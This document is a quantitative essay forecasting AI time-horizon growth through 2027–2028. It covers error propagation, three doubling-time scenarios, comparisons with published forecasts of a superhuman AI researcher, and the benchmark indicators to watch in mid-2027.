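If the 50% time horizon of the best deployed model keeps doubling every four months, it will be about 620 hours at the end of 2027. The calculation carries GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours forward from September 2026 to about 65 hours at the start of December, then adds 13 months:

65 × 2^(13/4) ≈ 620

The true value will almost certainly be different, so the forecaster also has to work out how far off 620 could be.

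### The size of the error

Growth multiplies the horizon, so its errors are easiest to handle in natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

ln H = ln H₀ + T × ln 2 / D

Here H₀ is the horizon today, D is the doubling time and T is the number of months ahead. A small error d in the doubling time changes the last term by T × d × ln 2 / D². If s is the error in ln H₀ and the two errors are independent, their squares add:

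σ = √(s² + (T × d × ln 2 / D²)²)

All three errors (s, d and σ) are standard deviations, so the true value should lie within one σ of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

If the forecaster knows the starting level to within a factor of two, s is ln 2, or 0.69. METR's measurements are about that precise. Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and if that is a 95% interval, one standard deviation is a factor of 1.9. For the doubling time, four months, plus or minus one, is reasonable. Three months is close to METR's estimate for models released since 2024, and five months matches the doubling time of the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks. After 13 months, the growth error is 13 × 1 × 0.69 / 16, or 0.56.

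| Forecast for the end of | Months ahead | Level error | Growth error | Combined | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| December 2027 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| December 2028 | 25 | 0.69 | 1.08 | 1.29 | 3.6 |

Dividing and multiplying 620 by 2.4 gives a range of about 250 to 1,500 hours for December 2027. An 80% interval is wider, at 200 to 1,950 hours. A much narrower range would be hard to defend, because year-ahead forecasts of AI revenue and time horizons have missed by factors of 1.7 to 1.9.

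The level error, from measuring today's models, and the growth error, from estimating the doubling time, are equal after 16 months. Better measurements of today's models therefore help most with shorter forecasts, and a more precise estimate of the doubling time helps most with longer ones. By December 2028, the growth error accounts for about 70% of the total variance. Halving it would reduce the combined error factor for that date from 3.6 to 2.4, while halving the level error would reduce it only to 3.1.

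The formula treats errors in both directions alike, but shortening the doubling time raises the forecast by a larger factor than lengthening it by the same amount lowers it. A doubling time of three months gives 1,300 hours in December 2027, about twice the central forecast, while five months gives 390 hours, lower than the central forecast by a factor of only 1.6.

### Errors that move together

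The level and growth errors are probably correlated, because a mistake in METR's few long tasks would affect both. The formula can account for this with an extra term under the square root, 2 × r × (level error) × (growth error), where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 raises the factor for December 2027 from 2.4 to 3.0.

| Source of error | Rough size for December 2027 | Main connection with other errors |
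|---|---|---|
| Starting level | factor of 2 | the same long tasks also affect the growth rate |
| Growth rate | factor of 1.8 | rises and falls with the starting level |
| Change of trend | factor of 2.6 down or 3.9 up | faster progress may lengthen safety reviews |
| Gap between tests and work | factor of 3.3 | an inflated test result also inflates the gap |
| Release delay | factor of 1.3 | lengthens when models become more dangerous |

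The error from a change of trend is based on the scenarios below. The error from the gap between tests and work is based on estimates that agents' test horizons are 3 to 33 times as long as their horizons on real tasks at OpenAI. The geometric midpoint of that range is 10, and each end is a factor of 3.3 away. Including this error widens the error factor for December 2027 from 2.4 to about 4.5, so a forecast of office work based on METR's chart is much less certain than a forecast of the chart itself.

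Some of these errors partly cancel. If METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra is double the true value, the measured gap between tests and real work is also doubled, so a forecast of real work that uses both numbers is unaffected. Starting from real work is simpler. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes on the company's research tasks, with a doubling time of five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 15 hours by December 2027, which implies 75% success on two-to-four-hour tasks if the success curve keeps its shape. Extrapolating the success rate directly gave 75% to 87%, so the two methods roughly agree.

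The release delay affects the forecast least. GPT-6 Astra's delay was perhaps three months. Compared with that, a two-month delay in 2027 would raise the horizon of deployed systems by 20%, and a five-month delay would lower it by 30%. Unusually fast progress would probably lead to longer reviews before release, so the range for deployed systems should be a little narrower than the range for internal models.

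### Three scenarios

The error formula assumes that one doubling time applies throughout the period. To allow for a change in the trend, a forecaster can define several scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities in the next table are illustrative rather than calculated, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

In the slower scenario, progress returns to roughly its pace before reasoning models, with a doubling time of seven months. This could happen if developers have already made the easiest gains from reinforcement learning and training compute grows more slowly. They are also putting more effort into safety. OpenAI reports that its documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area.

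The faster scenario extends Anthropic's recent pace to the whole frontier. METR estimated that pace at 1.9 times the old one and Ord at 1.4 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph, finds that a one-off jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. Multiplying the frontier's 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by 1.63 gives 24 points a year, or a doubling time of 2.5 months at five points per doubling.

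| | Slower | Same pace | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative weight | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| ECI points per year | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| 50% time horizon, June 2027 | 130 h | 220 h | 450 h |
| 50% time horizon, December 2027 | 235 h | 620 h | 2,400 h |
| Best ECI score, June 2027 | 176 | 179 | 185 |
| Best ECI score, December 2027 | 180 | 187 | 197 |
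| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, June 2027 | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| The same tasks, December 2027 | 73% | 82% | 87% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), June 2027 | 85% | 88% | 92% |
| OSWorld 2.0, December 2027 | 89% | 94% | 97% |

(The scenarios share one path until December 2026. The research figures assume that one request in ten is impossible, and the OSWorld figures that scores rise with capability as they do on Humanity's Last Exam.)

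In *coding*, the three December horizons correspond to about six weeks, three and a half months and more than a year of one person's work. AI would complete about half of the software tasks of that length that have clear instructions and automatic tests. If the 80% horizon stays at about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, it would be 17, 44 or 170 hours. A manager could then expect four out of five such tasks to succeed if each would take a person about two days in the slower scenario, or a month in the faster one.

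*Research* forecasts vary less across the scenarios than coding forecasts do, because success rates on research tasks of a few hours approach their ceiling in all of them. The scenarios differ more in the length of the tasks that researchers can delegate. Agents would still need a lot of human help to build infrastructure and write inference code in the slower scenario, but would probably do much of both in the faster one.

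*Computer use* scores on tests are already so high that they have little room to rise. An agent that completes 94% of its tasks instead of 89% fails about half as often, which matters to a company that runs thousands of tasks a day. But adoption will probably depend more on access, cost and the harm from a wrong click than on which scenario comes true.

No long data series exists for *work that depends on judgement*, so the scenarios give only rough expectations. If progress slows, people will continue to choose nearly all research directions. If it continues at the same pace, agents would occasionally produce a valuable proposal, which someone would have to find among many poor ones. In the faster scenario, models might double their horizons on checkable tasks every 2.5 months and still choose experiments badly. But if their judgement improves as quickly as their code, they will speed up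 research further, and the doubling time will fall below 2.5 months.

### What happens when the weights change

Each scenario also needs its own spread, because nobody knows the starting level exactly. The next table gives every scenario an error of a factor of two and adds up the results. The probability of passing 500 hours, for example, is 14% in the slower scenario, 62% at the same pace and 99% in the faster one. With weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, the total is

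0.25 × 14% + 0.50 × 62% + 0.25 × 99% ≈ 59%.

| Weights (slower / same / faster) | Over 170 h by June 2027 | Over 500 h by December 2027 | Over 2,000 h by December 2027 | Median, December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 64% | 59% | 17% | 640 h |
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 52% | 42% | 8% | 400 h |
| 10 / 40 / 50 | 75% | 76% | 32% | 1,150 h |

The middle row might suit someone who finds Ord's arguments about compute convincing, and the bottom row someone who expects what METR found at Anthropic to spread to other companies. The probabilities for June are still fairly close, with all three rows putting the chance of a one-month horizon (170 hours) by then between about one half and three quarters. The probabilities that a model will reach a year of work by December differ by a factor of four.

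With the first set of weights, the 80% interval for December 2027 runs from about 175 to 3,000 hours. This is wider than the formula's interval of 200 to 1,950 hours because it allows the growth rate to change.

### Forecasts published by others

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts five days after METR's study of Anthropic came out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the group's forecasters now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

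They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
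| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The methods are not fully independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Several use data from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their forecasts. If Anthropic's speed-up was mostly catching up, several of these dates would move later together.

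Another weakness of the method that gives February 2027 is that it treats a 1.7-fold speedup from AI as an established fact, although METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace runs from 1.3 to 3. After METR's report, the group kept only the model runs in which AI was speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance.

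Updating on uncertain evidence gives a more moderate result. Suppose a forecaster started with a 4% probability that the speed-up was about 1.7 and a 96% probability that it was about 1.2, and that METR's findings were ten times as likely in the first case. The probability of the larger speed-up would then be

(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 29%.

The factor of ten is invented, and the original 4% may have been too low because the model was wrong. The group examines several explanations for the model's failure without reaching a firm conclusion. Because the model has just failed a test, it is a weak basis for predicting a precise date, whichever of its runs we use.

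The same forecasters have changed their minds a lot this year. In February, the AI Futures Project calculated that if progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the estimated pace to 75%, which would move that period to between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, and it is easier to reach than an SAR. Lifland's median for an SAR went from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report.

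Large revisions can be reasonable, since new evidence should change a forecast. But if a forecaster's median can move by three years in one autumn, the range around it should be at least three years wide.

Zvi Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as a possibility. Still, if developers do nothing to slow down, he would be surprised if they had nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028.

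Some of the most alarming statements of November are harder to compare. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees "a reasonable chance" of a deadly disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months. His statement is about harm, which depends on how people use and control AI as well as on its capabilities, and "reasonable" could mean 5% or 40%. According to the article, even most people who worry about such risks think they are more likely a few years away than a few months.

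OpenAI aims to have a full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028, but it has not attached a probability to that target. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were much more cautious. In spring, they expected time horizons to grow at about the slower scenario's pace.

The International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), which introduced an early update to the report, concluded that capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off. That has proved correct. The article put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at about 25%, and the best score had passed 60% by September 2026. But all three scenarios above involve continued improvement, so this conclusion doesn't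 help to choose between them.

### Medians, conditions and definitions

Some disagreements between these forecasts disappear once the forecasters specify what they mean. A single year, for instance, can be a median or the most likely date. In a note added to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published it, while their medians were somewhat later.

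The most likely date comes before the median because waiting times have a long right tail: an event can't arrive before today but can be delayed for decades. Suppose a forecaster's median wait is three years, with an error of 0.8 in natural-log units. The most likely date is then about 19 months away, but the event has a 79% chance of coming later. A reader who mistakes the most likely date for the median will greatly overestimate the forecaster's confidence in an early arrival.

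Conditions matter too. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If someone gives an SAR in 2027 a 55% chance without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening, the overall probability is

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 20% = 48%.

So the same person could say that an SAR will "probably" arrive in 2027 in one conversation and "probably not" in another, without having changed their mind.

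Marcus and Lewis similarly disagree about what counts as success, though both can accept every number METR has published. Marcus considers 50% a low bar and points out that models would have plenty of room for improvement on METR's tasks if they had to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. Lewis notes that any success rate for scientific breakthroughs would transform the world, and a higher rate would be a bonus. A payroll department needs Marcus's standard, but a mathematician who can check proofs quickly can use a model that usually fails.

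Asking both sides of a disagreement to predict the same measurement helps show whether they disagree about facts. Naam and the AI Futures Project could both expect a 600-hour horizon on METR's tests in December 2027, since Naam accepts that such charts may be right about benchmarks. They would probably disagree about the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks, because Naam thinks the gap is growing. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree about facts, since they use the same definition of an SAR but give different probabilities. However, a single outcome provides little evidence for choosing between forecasts of 45% and 55%.

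People can also agree that progress will slow and still expect dramatic results soon. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, for example, predicts a slowdown but gives a median estimate of about three years until artificial general intelligence.

### What to look for in mid-2027

By the end of June 2027, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index should be more informative about the pace of progress than METR's next time horizon. Even if METR reported a horizon of 450 hours, exactly what the faster scenario predicts, an error of a factor of two would make that result only 1.7 times as likely in the faster scenario as in the same-pace scenario. The faster scenario's weight would rise from 25% to about 43%, still slightly below the same-pace scenario's 49%.

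Suppose instead that the best ECI score is 185, again what the faster scenario predicts. Epoch AI's prediction interval for record models implies an error of about 3 points. With that error, the score would raise the probability of the faster scenario to about 74% and reduce that of the slower one to less than 1%. A score of 176 would favour the slower scenario, but less strongly, because the same-pace forecast is only 3 points higher. The best released model may also understate progress if a stronger one is waiting for a safety review.

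Forecasters should read OpenAI's success rates by type of task. An overall rate near 78% on two-to-four-hour tasks would fit the faster scenario, but researchers could also reach that rate by delegating more monitoring. A rise from 25% to over 50% for inference code would be more convincing evidence of that scenario. If the 80% horizon stayed flat while benchmark scores rose, that would support Naam's claim that the gap is widening. OpenAI wants governments to require all AI laboratories to publish such indicators, and comparable figures from Anthropic would help most.

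The NanoGPT contest gives one measure of research judgement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in training speed, but stresses that this figure is uncertain. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and some other apparent improvements turned out to be noise. An agent that gained 4% for $10,000 would match the human rate at that budget. The faster scenario deserves more weight if a model released by June does this with original ideas rather than parameter adjustments, or if AI designs a few evaluations that METR's staff want to use.

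Anthropic's internal index will be worth rechecking when the models of early 2027 can be added. If its acceleration came mostly from the jump to Mythos, the new models should pull METR's ratio of 1.9 down towards Ord's 1.4, but if AI is increasingly speeding up research, the ratio should hold or rise. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers, which may give outsiders a better view than they had in 2026. Critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, so a second group's analysis of the same data would be valuable.

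Slow results in June could leave forecasters less certain. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that new data should narrow a forecast on average, but evidence for a later date can widen it by spreading the remaining probability over more years. Someone who now expects an SAR in 2027 and sees an ECI score of 176 might move their median to 2029, with a range reaching well into the 2030s.
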